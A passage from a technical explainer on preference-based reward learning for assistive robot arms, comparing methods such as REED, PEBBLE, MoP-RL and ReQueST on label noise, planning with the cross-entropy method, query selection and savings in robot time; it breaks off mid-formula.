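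Before each batch of queries, REED trains the representation on every transition the robot has recorded, using one of two losses. The distillation loss makes the predicted encoding of the next state similar to the actual one. The contrastive loss trains the network to pick out the true next state from a batch of candidates. Distillation has a degenerate solution in which every state gets the same encoding, and training often converged to it on simulated manipulation tasks, where successive observations were very similar. The contrastive loss was more robust.

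Metcalf and colleagues added REED to PEBBLE and report that the combination performed as well with 50 labels as existing methods did with 500 on three simulated walking and running tasks. The scores below compare each policy's return with that of a policy trained on the true reward, averaged over training, so a score of 1 means the two did equally well. The labels came from a synthetic labeller that made no mistakes, and the REED column shows the better of the two versions for each task.

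| Task | PEBBLE, 50 labels | REED, 50 labels | PEBBLE, 500 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, walking | 0.38 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| Two-legged walker, walking | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| "Cheetah", running | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.86 |

"The same performance" slightly overstates the result. REED with 50 labels beat PEBBLE with 500 on one task and reached 89% and 81% of its score on the other two. The four-legged result is uncertain because REED's best score is 0.65 in the paper's main table and 0.83 in its detailed table, though both exceed 0.56. With 50 labels each, REED still scored much higher than PEBBLE on all three tasks.

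Any extra training task might have produced part of this improvement. To check, Metcalf and colleagues ran the walker from camera images and replaced the prediction of consequences with a task of matching altered versions of the same image. With 50 labels, this scored 0.06, the same as PEBBLE, while the two versions of REED scored 0.18 and 0.28. That supports their explanation, at least for locomotion.

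The results for robot arms are weaker. On a simulated button-pressing task with 2,500 labels, REED scored 0.49 and PEBBLE 0.37, but PEBBLE with REED's network design and no prediction task scored 0.58. Encoding the state and action separately seems to have helped more on this task than learning to predict the consequences of actions. With 10,000 labels, REED and PEBBLE scored about the same.

REED reduces the number of labels needed, but it does not plan in a model. It uses its next-state predictor only to train the representation, not to generate behaviour for people to compare. REED still trained its policy in the simulated environment for 500,000 to a million steps. Its representation training could be combined with planning in a learned dynamics model, though MoP-RL does not do this. A robot with such a model already has stored transitions, which could train the representation before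 the first query.

### Unreliable answers

The synthetic labeller in Liu and colleagues' experiments never makes a mistake and skips any pair whose true rewards are too close. Real users misread clips, press the wrong key and change their minds. The Bradley–Terry model allows for such errors only when the predicted returns are close. If they differ by 5, it gives a contrary answer a probability of 0.7% and a loss of about 5, so a single mistake on an obvious pair can cause a large update to the reward model in the wrong direction.

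Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, even when the better option is clear. This changes the predicted probability from P to 0.9P + 0.05, which reduces the loss for that mistaken answer from 5 to about 2.9.

Metcalf and colleagues measured the effect of wrong labels by reversing 10% of the labels. With 500 labels, PEBBLE's score fell from 0.74 to 0.61 on the two-legged walker and from 0.56 to 0.48 on the four-legged robot. The contrastive version of REED still scored higher than PEBBLE, but its score on the four-legged robot fell more, from 1.1 to 0.64.

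Labeling mistakes can do far more damage than this. *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) tested Meta-Reward-Net, an extension of PEBBLE, on a simulated button-pressing task. The policy succeeded in 16% of trials when 10% of the labels were wrong, and in 2.3% when 15% were wrong. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded every time.

Near-identical pairs need separate treatment because a forced choice between them is mostly noise. If the user declares a tie instead, the algorithm counts it as half a preference in each direction, so the loss is lowest when the predicted returns are equal. Allowing ties seems to help. When Metcalf and colleagues let the synthetic labeller declare ties on very close pairs, PEBBLE's score with 500 labels rose from 0.74 to 0.84 on the two-legged walker and from 0.56 to 0.66 on the four-legged robot, but did not change on the cheetah.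 The scores varied by about 0.2 between runs, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

Users may call two clips a tie when they actually can't tell which is better. For example, two imagined clips might differ only in how hard the arm presses, which the video does not show. A user who sees no difference may call it a tie, which trains the reward model to treat light and heavy pressure as equally good. If the user can choose "I can't tell" instead, the algorithm can discard the query.

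Blurred predictions cause a similar problem, because the algorithm assigns the user's answer to the predicted state that the image is meant to show. If blur makes firm contact look like a near miss, the answer trains the reward model to give firm contact the wrong score. These errors all shift the score in the same direction, so collecting more answers does not average them out. By contrast, if the image faithfully shows the predicted state, the user's opinion of that state is valid even if the prediction is wrong about where the real arm would end up.

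### Rewards that latch onto the wrong feature

A learned reward can be wrong even when the user answers every comparison correctly. Suppose the arm raises its elbow whenever it reaches the itch, and the user always prefers the clips in which it gets there. A reward model that scores the raised elbow will predict all of these choices, and held-out ones too if the same coincidence holds in them. The error appears only when a planner maximises the reward by raising the elbow without going near the itch. *A Study of Causal Confusion in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2023) examines this problem.

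Such confusion is unlikely in Liu and colleagues' itch task, because the state contains only the vector to the itch and the force. A camera image would also show the elbow, the lighting and the pattern on the sleeve, any of which could happen to correlate with the user's preferences. A natural defence is to keep asking the user about behaviour that the current reward favours. If the reward has learned to favour a raised elbow, the user will see an arm with its elbow in the air, nowhere near the itch, and reject it, which gives the reward model an example where a raised elbow was not preferred.

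Another check is to freeze the reward and train a policy on it from scratch. A reward may work only for the policy trained alongside it, since all its training clips came from that policy. Metcalf and colleagues ran this test on REED and PEBBLE. On the two-legged walker, the new policies usually did slightly worse than the originals, which suggests that both methods' rewards had overfitted to the behaviour in their training clips. With more than 200 labels on the four-legged robot, policies trained on the frozen REED reward did better than the originals.

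### Adding a prior reward

An engineer can often write down part of the reward even if the whole is out of reach. "Move the hand towards the object" is a useful hint for most manipulation tasks. The Residual Reward Models of Cao and colleagues keep such a hint as a fixed prior reward r⁰ and learn a correction r′ from preferences:

r̂(s, a) = r⁰(s, a) + r′(s, a, r⁰(s, a))

The sum of the prior and the correction goes into the Bradley–Terry model, and only the correction changes during training. Cao and colleagues tried three sources for the prior: a hand-written guess, code that GPT-5 wrote from a description of the task, and a reward inferred from demonstrations. On simulated button pressing, when they loaded a reward inferred from demonstrations into a network and fine-tuned it on preferences, success levelled off at 20%. When they kept the same reward as a fixed prior and learned a correction,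 success reached 100%. They attribute the lower success rate to the abrupt change of training objective when fine-tuning begins. This may be less of a problem for D-REX, which uses the same preference loss before and after the real answers arrive.

Much of the method's success comes from the correction. In tests on two tasks, policies trained on a prior alone succeeded at most 60% of the time, while the full method reached 100%, even with a prior multiplied by −1. The correction receives the prior's value as an input, so it can learn to reverse it. The prior also limited the damage from wrong labels. With 10% of labels wrong, the version with a hand-written prior succeeded 98.8% of the time, compared with 16% for Meta-Reward-Net alone. With 15% wrong, the success rate of the version with the prior fell to 46%.

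These results came from a program that answered up to thousands of queries. Cao and colleagues also asked five volunteers to answer a total of 400 queries about opening a window in simulation, and their method learned faster than PEBBLE. However, the interface displayed each segment's cumulative reward above the animation as a reference, so the volunteers could have used the scores as well as their own judgement of the behaviour. The policies tested on a physical Franka arm were trained in a physics simulator on synthetic preferences, so those tests provide little evidence about human answers or learned dynamics models.

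A prior can also limit the user's influence. A tanh function keeps the correction between −1 and 1 at each step. Cao and colleagues scale down priors that vary more widely than this, but a rare, extreme value can still fall outside the range. If the prior subtracts 3 for touching a particular spot, a user who wants the arm to scratch there cannot fully cancel the penalty through their answers.

### Foundation models as labellers

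*PRIMT* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) goes further in saving human time by having foundation models, large models pre-trained on broad data, answer the queries instead of a person. A language model receives each trajectory as a structured list of numbers, which suits questions about timing and order. A vision-language model receives selected frames, which suit questions about where things ended up.

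PRIMT queries a vision-language model and a language model several times each about the same pair of trajectories, shuffling the order of the two, and takes each model's majority answer. Its confidence in that answer is normally the average of the model's mean reported confidence when giving it and the share of votes it received. If four of five votes agree and their mean reported confidence is 0.9, the result is (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85. A set of weighted logical rules then combines the two models' answers. When they conflict, the rules favour the vision-language model if the trajectories look very different and the language model if they differ more in smoothness of motion. When both models have low confidence, the rules favour a label of "undecided".

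The language model also writes trajectories, some of which provide more meaningful comparisons early in training. For others, which address credit assignment, it makes the smallest change to a preferred trajectory that would reverse the preference. An extra loss then trains the reward model to change its scores at the edited steps and keep its other scores the same. Wang and colleagues report that PRIMT outperformed earlier foundation-model methods and scripted baselines on eight simulated tasks, and they also demonstrated it on a real Kinova Jaco arm.

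PRIMT learns without any answers from the user, so the reward reflects the models' interpretation of a brief written task description. That is probably adequate for closing a drawer, where most people would agree on what success looks like, but much less adequate for scratching an itch. If the description omits that this user likes a firm touch, the models will not learn it by voting repeatedly, and high confidence shows only that they answer consistently. General-purpose robot reward models have the same limitation.

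With a residual model, the user's answers still train the reward, but the prior has most influence over behaviours the user has never compared. It therefore makes sense to use priors and foundation models for what nearly all users share, such as moving towards the itch and avoiding the face, and to use the few comparisons a user has patience for to learn pressure, speed and rhythm. To check whether the answers had any effect, a designer can set aside about 30 of the user's comparisons and test whether the final reward predicts them better than the prior alone. With 30 pairs, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so the test would detect only a large improvement.

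## Planning with the learned models and choosing what people compare

With a dynamics model and a reward model, a robot can score any sequence of commands before it moves. There are too many sequences to try them all, so the robot needs a planner, an algorithm that searches for a good sequence by testing a limited number. Each test produces a predicted trajectory, and the robot can also ask the user to compare some of these trajectories next.

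### The cross-entropy method

Liu and colleagues plan with the cross-entropy method (CEM), which samples action sequences in rounds and gradually concentrates on the most promising ones:

1. The planner starts with a bell curve for each command in the plan, described by a mean and a standard deviation.
2. It draws a set of action sequences from these curves.
3. For each sequence, the dynamics model predicts the trajectory and the reward model adds up the predicted rewards.
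4. The planner keeps the sequences with the highest totals, called the elites.
5. It replaces the mean and standard deviation of each curve with those of the elites, then returns to step 2.

After a fixed number of rounds, the means form the plan.

Suppose the tip of the scratching arm is 4 cm from the itch and moves only along a straight line. Each command can move it up to 3 cm in either direction, and the plan has two commands. The predicted reward for each step is minus the remaining distance in centimetres. The planner draws six sequences:

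| Commands (cm) | Predicted distance after each step (cm) | Predicted return | Elite? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2 | 1, 1 | −2 | Yes |
| 2, 1 | 2, 1 | −3 | Yes |
| 1, 1 | 3, 2 | −5 | No |
| 0, 3 | 4, 1 | −5 | No |
| 2, −2 | 2, 4 | −6 | No |
| −1, 2 | 5, 3 | −8 | No |

With two elites, the new means are 2.5 and 1.5, and both standard deviations are 0.5. Using the means as a plan gives a predicted return of −1.5, which is better than any of the six samples. The next round samples around them and will probably get close to the best possible plan, 3 cm followed by 1 cm.

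Real planners draw many more samples. *LeWorldModel* (2026) uses 300 sequences in each of 30 rounds, or 9,000 imagined rollouts for one plan. Even then, the cross-entropy method (CEM) may settle on a plan that is better than similar plans but not the best overall, and the search gets harder as the number of commands grows.

Averaging the elites can also produce a bad plan. If half of them pass an armrest on the left and half on the right, their mean runs into it. Liu and colleagues execute the mean of the final round. *World-Model Gradient Refinement in CEM* (Cai, Stolzenburg and Obst, 2026) instead uses the best single sequence from any round. This avoids averaging two routes, but the plan then depends on one prediction, and the sequence may rank best only because the model overestimated it.

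### Replanning after each command

In model predictive control (MPC), the robot executes only the first k commands of its plan, observes where it has ended up and plans again from there. Liu and colleagues use k = 1. In the example, the robot would execute the 2.5 cm command. If the sleeve drags and the tip moves only 2 cm, the next plan starts from the measured position, 2 cm from the itch, so the 0.5 cm error doesn't carry over.

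The robot runs a complete search for every command, so prediction errors can build up only over the length of one plan, called the planning horizon, however long the task lasts. To shorten each search, *Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models* (2025) starts from the previous plan, shifted forward by one step. Its random commands are also correlated over time, so successive movements cancel out less often.

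A short horizon limits the damage from model errors but can make the robot miss plans whose reward comes later. If the arm has to move away from the itch to get around the armrest, every short plan that starts this way scores worse than staying put. A longer horizon can fix this, and so can a value function, a network that estimates the total reward after the plan ends. *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses both. It learns its dynamics, reward and value models from scratch while a simulated arm practises manipulation tasks and a synthetic labeller answers the queries. On three tasks, performance improved as the horizon grew from 7 to 11 steps, but planning took more computation.

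### How model errors misdirect a search

Cai and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a plan may be poor. With a ranking error, the model scores a bad sequence above a good one. With a search error, the planner misses a sequence that the model would have scored higher. More searching can reduce search errors but can't correct ranking errors. In preference-based learning, a ranking error may come from the dynamics model, the reward model or both.

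CEM is sensitive to early ranking errors because it uses the elites from each round to decide where to sample next. If the model overestimates several similar sequences in the first round, the planner moves towards them and may never sample the good ones.

Cai and colleagues measured this effect on two simulated robots, a walker and a cheetah, using learned dynamics models. They ran searches in pairs, with both searches starting from the same state and the same 256 candidates. In the ordinary search, they used the learned model to choose the first 32 elites. In the corrected search, they executed all 256 candidates in the simulator and used the 32 that did best. Both searches then continued for three more rounds with the same learned model. The corrected search ended with a better plan on average in all 12 combinations of robot and random seed.

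However, the four types of model that Cai and colleagues trained were little better than guessing. By the final round, they picked the better of two candidates only about 50% of the time for the walker and 52% for the cheetah. The correction would probably help a more accurate model less. A real robot can't make this correction, since it would have to execute every candidate before choosing one.

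### Random sampling and gradients

The simplest alternative to CEM is random shooting, which draws all its sequences at once from a fixed distribution and keeps the best. *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (2026) describes random shooting and CEM as the traditional ways to plan by sampling. Random shooting is fast because the computer can test every sequence in parallel, but it needs far more samples as plans get longer. Suppose a plan works only if every command falls in the right fifth of its range. One sample in 3,125 will work with five commands, but only about one in 10 million with ten. This coarse search does give some protection from model errors, because it rarely finds the unusual sequences whose rewards the model badly overestimates.

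Because the dynamics and reward models are neural networks, a gradient-based planner can calculate how a small change to each command would affect the predicted return. It changes all the commands in the direction that raises the return, then repeats the process. It improves one trajectory instead of sampling hundreds, so it copes better with large numbers of commands. However, the model's errors can also lead it into situations unlike the training data.

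Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, compared the predicted distance to a goal with the actual distance in a simulator. In a maze task, the difference grew as gradient-based planning proceeded, but there was almost no difference with CEM. Gradient-based planning succeeded in 68% of maze trials and CEM in 92%. In a task of pushing a T-shaped block, the rates were 76% and 92%. CEM probably did better because a model error confined to a small region affects only a few of its samples, whereas following a gradient can lead straight into that region. CEM is still vulnerable to model errors, as the test with the walker and cheetah showed.

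Agrawal and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to execute the gradient planner's sequences in the simulator and retrain the world model on the results, which raised success in the maze to 88% but made no difference to block pushing. The other was adversarial training, which makes small changes to the recorded states and actions, chosen to make the prediction as wrong as possible, and trains the model to predict correctly despite them. This makes the predicted outcome vary more smoothly with the commands. Gradient-based planning then succeeded in 98% of maze trials and 92% of block-pushing trials, matching or beating CEM in about a tenth of the time.

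Even so, it took between a few seconds and a couple of minutes to plan one horizon of block pushing on a powerful graphics processor, while CEM took between a few minutes and more than half an hour. Cai and colleagues used CEM with a smaller world model and plans of only three steps, and it took about 8 milliseconds per decision. The size of the model and the length of the plan can therefore affect planning time more than the choice of planner does.

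Cai and colleagues also combined the two approaches by using gradient steps to improve the eight best candidates in each CEM round. With 52 trained models, they compared this with using the same nominal amount of computing for extra samples. On tasks scored out of 1,000, the combination added an average of 68 points with the ten models for which they had predicted large gains, and 0.2 points with the other 42. In earlier tests, the gradient steps had raised the plan's predicted score in 51 of the 52 cases, so a better predicted score often brought little real benefit.

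Nine of the ten models with large predicted gains controlled a simulated dog or humanoid, which needs dozens of commands at once. An assistive arm has far fewer joints, so plain CEM may be enough. Plain CEM was also faster, taking 8 milliseconds per decision compared with 41 for the combined method, because gradient steps have to run one after another. A robot that needs a command every 20 milliseconds could use plain CEM but not the combined method.

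### Training a policy on imagined rollouts

Another option is to do most of the computing before the robot acts. The current policy starts from a recorded state and chooses actions, the dynamics model predicts the results for several steps, and the reward model scores them. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the policy to raise the predicted reward. After many repetitions, the robot can choose each action with one quick pass through the policy network.

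The drawback is that the policy is tied to the reward it trained on. If the user's latest answers show that the arm presses too hard, CEM can use the updated reward model in its next plan, while a policy needs more training first. Policy training is also more exposed to model error, because thousands of updates push the policy towards whatever the same models score highly, often over longer rollouts than a planner uses. The four-legged robots described earlier learned from imagined rollouts of 100 steps, while Cai and colleagues planned 3 or 15 steps ahead.

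Nabail and colleagues' UBP2 uses both planning and a learned policy. While the user is still answering queries, it plans each action and trains the policy on imagined rollouts in the background. Once the query budget is used up, the robot switches to the policy, which is faster. This division is sensible because the robot plans during the period when the reward changes most. If the user's preferences change later, though, the policy will need retraining.

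The two methods can also be combined. Cai and colleagues start each CEM search from commands proposed by a trained policy instead of random ones.

### Reusing the planner's trajectories as queries

A planner that tests hundreds of trajectories for each command normally discards all of them once it has chosen. MoP-RL, the method of Liu and colleagues, keeps some to show to the user. In each episode it works as follows:

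1. The algorithm picks one time step at random.
2. The robot plans and acts as usual. At the chosen step, the algorithm saves a fixed number of imagined trajectories from every round of CEM. It takes them at random from the elites in the final round and from the non-elites in earlier rounds.
3. At the end of the episode, the algorithm considers the possible pairs of saved trajectories and selects the N pairs whose answers should be most informative.
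4. The user compares each pair, and the algorithm adds the answers to its data.
5. Every few episodes, it refits the reward model to all the answers so far.

All the trajectories in one episode start from the same state, so the user compares different ways of continuing from one situation. Choosing a new time step in each episode varies the situation. The extra computation is small because the planner has already produced the rollouts. For example, saving ten trajectories from each of five rounds would give 50 trajectories and 1,225 possible pairs. Comparing all the pairs with four reward networks would require only 200 predicted returns, one per network for each trajectory.

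Saving trajectories from only the final round would be simpler, but they would be too similar, because by then CEM has narrowed its search to small variations on one plan. In the earlier example, the final round might contain one plan with commands of 3 and 1 cm and another with commands of 2.9 and 1 cm. Their returns are −1.0 and −1.2, and the tip positions in the two clips never differ by more than a millimetre. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the user would pick the better clip only 55% of the time, so the answer would be mostly noise.

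Sequences from early rounds vary much more, and some pairs are too easy to compare. A person comparing the first-round sequences with returns of −2 and −8 would prefer the one with the higher return 99.8% of the time, so their answer would add almost no information if the reward model already predicts those returns. Pairs drawn from different rounds cover the range between these extremes.

The late rounds are still worth including because they show what the current reward model scores highly, such as a raised elbow, and let the user reject it. Liu and colleagues also add the RND exploration bonus to the predicted reward during planning, which steers the search, and so the saved trajectories, towards less familiar states.

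### Measuring how informative an answer would be

MoP-RL ranks pairs by information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty about the user's reward function r. If y is the user's answer to a query and D is the set of answers so far, the information gain is:

I(r; y | D) = H(y | D) − E[H(y | r, D)]

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a choice between two options with probabilities p and 1 − p, it is:

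h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The entropy of the user's answer is 1 bit when p, the probability that the user prefers trajectory A, is 0.5, and zero when the answer is certain. MoP-RL uses an ensemble of reward networks as a sample of the reward functions the user might have, and each network predicts p. The information gain is the entropy of their average prediction minus the average entropy of their separate predictions.

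Four networks might make any of these sets of predictions:

| Predicted chance of choosing A | Entropy of the average | Average of the entropies | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.05, 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |

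When all four networks predict 0.5, the user's answer would not show which network is right. When two predict 0.95 and the other two predict 0.05, two of them will be badly wrong whichever option the user chooses.

*Asking Easy Questions* (2019) explains the formula as the robot's uncertainty about the answer minus the person's uncertainty when giving it. The best queries are therefore hard for the robot to predict but easy for the person to answer. A simpler rule, which scores queries only by how close the average prediction is to 0.5, does not distinguish these queries from ones the person would answer at random. It would rate the top and bottom rows of the table equally.

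The formula measures how easy two clips are to compare only by the difference in their predicted returns, so it may favour two scratches that differ greatly in force but look identical on video. A system for real users should also check that they can see the difference.

Another limitation is that an answer can be informative without helping the robot do the task. For example, the networks' predictions might differ greatly on which of two terrible scratches is worse. Nabail and colleagues therefore favour pairs with both high predicted reward and high uncertainty about that reward. Across ten simulated manipulation tasks, UBP2's success rate averaged 76% over the course of training, compared with 69% without this selection rule. On a door-opening task, choosing queries by entropy alone gave an average success rate of 0.1%. The results varied widely between runs, so the size of the advantage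 is uncertain.

UBP2's planner also favors uncertain plans by adding a bonus wherever the ensembles of reward, dynamics or value models disagree. Removing the bonus for uncertain dynamics lowered average success from 76% to 70%, while removing the one for uncertain rewards barely changed it, at 75.5%. The user compares segments that the robot has actually executed, so UBP2 needs this exploration to produce varied queries. Like the RND bonus, UBP2's bonus would need a separate safety limit on a physical arm beside a person.

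*CRED* (2026) chooses environments as well as trajectories, because how much a comparison between two paths reveals depends on the setting. If the skin is bare and healthy, comparing a direct path with a detour may reveal only that the user likes speed. Placing a bandage on the direct path would show whether the user cares more about speed or about avoiding the bandage. With a learned dynamics model, this works only if the training data included bandages.

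### ReQueST: synthesising queries from scratch

MoP-RL can ask only about trajectories that its planner happened to test. Reddy and colleagues instead search directly for useful queries. Their method, ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization), starts with a model of likely initial states and a dynamics model. It then generates one trajectory for each of four objectives:

- **Uncertain.** The trajectory maximises disagreement within an ensemble of reward models. The measure is mathematically the same as information gain, applied to labels for single steps instead of comparisons.
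- **High reward.** The trajectory maximises the predicted reward, which reveals behaviour that the reward model wrongly favours.
- **Low reward.** The trajectory minimises the predicted reward, which adds examples of dangerous behaviour that ordinary data rarely contain.
- **Novel.** The trajectory is as different as possible from those already labelled. This helps early on, when the ensemble's disagreement is not yet a reliable guide.

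In ReQueST, people label every transition in a trajectory as good, neutral or unsafe, rather than comparing trajectories in pairs. Each category has a fixed reward. A 50-step car-racing trajectory therefore requires 50 labels. Each label counts as one query, so ReQueST's query totals can't be compared with the number of pairwise choices in other work. Liu and colleagues argue that labelling every transition is a much greater burden on the user. However, the labels show exactly which step was unsafe, which an algorithm would have to infer from comparisons. Reddy and colleagues suggest that the same trajectories could also be used for comparisons.

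An optimiser that only pursued these objectives could produce nonsense, such as an arm that jumps across the room between two steps. ReQueST therefore maximises:

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

Here J is one of the four objectives and p(τ) is the likelihood of the trajectory under the learned models. An unlikely trajectory has a very negative log p, so this term penalizes unrealistic trajectories. At λ = 0 there is no penalty. Reddy and colleagues write λ = ∞ for a version in which every state must be the one the dynamics model predicts from the previous state and action.

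In ReQueST, the robot plans with the dynamics model and the learned reward only after the labelling. Liu and colleagues contrast this with MoP-RL, which plans throughout training with the reward learned so far. The methods differ less than this contrast suggests, because ReQueST's high-reward queries also show what the current reward model favours.

### When unrealistic queries help

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST with simulated users who labelled states using a known reward function. In a two-dimensional navigation task, a point had to reach a goal region and avoid a trap. During training it started in the corner near the goal, but in the test it started in the opposite corner, with the trap in its way. Each query consisted of a single move from the starting corner to a new position.

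With λ = 0, that position could be anywhere on the map. At first, the reward model had been trained on only a few poor demonstrations and wrongly predicted high reward beyond the goal, so the high-reward queries showed states there, which the simulated user labelled neutral. Later, the low-reward queries were concentrated inside the trap, and the uncertain ones around the edges of the trap and the goal. The final reward model recognised every unsafe state, and the agent never entered the trap. Agents whose reward models were trained only on rollouts from the training environment never completed the test, and 75% of their attempts ended in the trap.

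With λ = ∞, ReQueST could not have generated a query about the trap. The point could move at most 0.01 units per step on a map one unit wide, so one realistic move from the starting corner ended near it. Unrealistic queries helped because they were not bound by this limit, and a position on a map is easy to label regardless of how the point got there.

Reddy and colleagues wrote the navigation model by hand, so the experiment does not test learned dynamics. They chose the starting positions so that λ = 0 should work and λ = ∞ should fail. When the agent started from the same place in training and testing, ReQueST did no better than the simpler methods and sometimes did worse. Its advantage in this task came from asking people about places that the training rollouts missed.

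The Car Racing video game was a harder test, with a world model learned from images. The simulated user labelled driving onto new road as good, leaving the road as unsafe and staying on road already covered as neutral. In ReQueST's high-reward trajectories, the car followed the road around a bend, and in its low-reward ones, the car left the road as quickly as possible. The car slowed down at the edge of the road in the uncertain trajectories and stood still in the novel ones, because the training data mostly showed it moving. ReQueST again outperformed methods in which the user labelled only real rollouts. It also did better than random trajectories from the same world model, so choosing the queries carefully helped, as did generating them with the model.

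In this game, λ = ∞ worked best. The car started from similar positions in training and testing, so there was less to gain from impossible states. The model also turned unrealistic states into strange images. Even with a strong penalty, some trajectories were incomprehensible until Reddy and colleagues started every trajectory from a real recorded state and changed how they represented the later states. They suggest that people would struggle to label unrealistic images. This is plausible, but no people took part, so the experiment can't show how much of the problem was human confusion.

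The value of each objective also depended on the task. Removing the low-reward queries did the most harm in Car Racing, where they supplied examples of leaving the road. In navigation, only the removal of the uncertain queries did harm. For a robot arm that scratches, low-reward queries could supply examples of excessive force. Rahtz and colleagues later used ReQueST with real people in their 3D arena.

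### Choosing a query method

The three approaches make different demands:

| Source of queries | Extra computing | What the user waits for | What the dynamics model must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectories saved from planning, as in MoP-RL | Little, because the rollouts already exist | The robot to finish an episode | Predict short clips accurately enough to judge |
| Synthesised trajectories, as in ReQueST | A separate search for every trajectory | The search, unless it runs in advance | Stay believable while an optimiser looks for extremes |
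| Executed trajectories, as in UBP2 | Only the ranking of pairs | The robot to perform the behaviour | Guide the robot, but not generate the clips |

Saved trajectories are a good default when the robot already plans with CEM and the predicted clips are clear. Synthesis is worth the extra computing when ordinary plans don't include important situations, particularly dangerous ones. If the model's predictions look wrong or leave out details that matter, executed trajectories are better for comparison, as long as the robot can perform them safely.

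How long the user waits depends on how often the computer has to search for new queries. Suppose it takes 20 seconds to find the best query and the user takes 4 seconds to answer. Choosing 60 queries one at a time takes 24 minutes, 20 of which the user spends waiting. If the same 20-second search selects ten queries at once, the session takes 6 minutes, with only 2 minutes of waiting. But the later queries in each batch can't take account of answers to the earlier ones, and some may be near-duplicates.

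*Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018) reports that choosing queries in batches led to more learning than choosing the same number at random. Choosing one query at a time was generally even better but much slower, and it performed poorly on two tasks. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) suggests starting with small batches and increasing their size over time, which makes sense because early answers tend to change the reward model most. MoP-RL, which uses batches of N pairs, could likewise start with a small N and increase it, skipping any pair that closely resembles one already in the batch.

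The realism setting should depend on where the model is accurate and what the user can judge. If people watch videos of a scratching arm, a designer should start from recorded states and only use transitions that the dynamics model predicts. Looser limits are reasonable when the state is a simple position that the user can judge without seeing how the robot got there.

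## Counting the robot time and human time saved

*Efficient Preference-Based RL Using Learned Dynamics Models*, the website for a paper by Liu, Datta and colleagues, claims that MoP-RL needs significantly fewer interactions with the environment than model-free learning. Their experiments support this if the count starts when the user begins answering queries, but by then training the dynamics model has already used a lot of data. Whether the method saves robot time overall depends mostly on how many users share that model.

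### The MoP-RL experiments

Liu and colleagues tested MoP-RL in four simulated domains and compared it with PEBBLE in three of them. Both methods received the same number of answers in each domain, so the experiments measure savings in robot time, not human time. The answers all came from the error-free synthetic labeller.

The simplest domain is a two-dimensional maze, where the state is the agent's position and each action is a force on the agent. The labeller preferred trajectories that reached the far right wall and then the top-right corner, so it could rank two failed attempts by how far each one got. A person who only cared about finishing might not make that distinction. Each method learned from 60 answers, and the success rates below come from 16 test rollouts.

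| Training rollouts | PEBBLE | MoP-RL | MoP-RL with two demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | – | 0% | 100% |
| 24 | – | 56% | 100% |
| 30 | – | 100% | 100% |
| 50 | 6% | – | – |
| 100 | 81% | – | – |
| 200 | 100% | – | – |

MoP-RL reached 100% with 30 training rollouts and PEBBLE with 200. However, PEBBLE crossed that threshold somewhere between the tested values of 100 and 200, and MoP-RL somewhere between 24 and 30, so the true ratio of rollouts needed could be anywhere from about three to eight. A perfect score on 16 rollouts is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a policy that succeeds 90% of the time would achieve a perfect score in nearly a fifth of such tests.

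In the second domain the agent sees an image of the same maze instead of its coordinates. Each method learned from 1,000 answers.

| Method | Rollouts before any queries | Training rollouts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 2,000 | 3,300 | 0% |
| PEBBLE | 5,000 | 3,300 | 0% |
| MoP-RL | 2,000 | 800 | 25% |
| MoP-RL with demonstrations | 2,000 | 800 | 68.8% |

The paper's results table lists two demonstrations, but its text and the website both give ten. The comparison with PEBBLE is the fairest on data, since PEBBLE had at least as many rollouts as MoP-RL at every stage. It may be less fair on design, because earlier work had tested PEBBLE only on low-dimensional states and Liu and colleagues had to adapt it to work with images. PEBBLE never succeeded, and a poor adaptation may be the reason.

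The third domain is the itch-scratching task, with 80 answers for each method. The rewards are averages over four test rollouts, with standard errors.

| Method | Training rollouts | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 100 | −46.1 ± 1.4 |
| MoP-RL | 8 | −26.9 ± 6.8 |

MoP-RL did better with less than a tenth of the training rollouts. The difference of 19.2 is about 2.8 times its standard error, which would be convincing with a large sample but is only suggestive with four rollouts per method. PEBBLE may also have needed more training. In the first maze it improved from 81% to 100% between 100 and 200 rollouts, but here its training stopped at 100 rollouts. The average reward also doesn't show how often either arm reached the itch and pressed gently enough.

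In the last domain, the Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, learned to do a backflip. The labeller used a reward that Christiano and colleagues had written by hand for this trick. Liu and colleagues show images of one successful flip but give no success rate or comparison with PEBBLE, so the experiment shows only that the method can produce a backflip.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test noisy answers or measure the safety benefits. They planned to follow up with a user study and physical robots.

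### Adding the data collected beforehand

In the low-dimensional maze, MoP-RL used 1,000 trajectories to train its dynamics model before the first query, while PEBBLE used 150 to explore. This brings the total for one user to 1,030 trajectories for MoP-RL and 350 for PEBBLE. In itch scratching, MoP-RL used 2,500 trajectories before the first query and PEBBLE used 150, for totals of 2,508 and 250. If only one person will ever use the robot, PEBBLE needs far less robot time in both tasks.

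More users change the result because they can share the dynamics model. Let D be the number of trajectories used for the dynamics model and E the number PEBBLE uses to explore. Let M and P be the training rollouts per user for MoP-RL and PEBBLE. For n users, MoP-RL costs:

D + Mn

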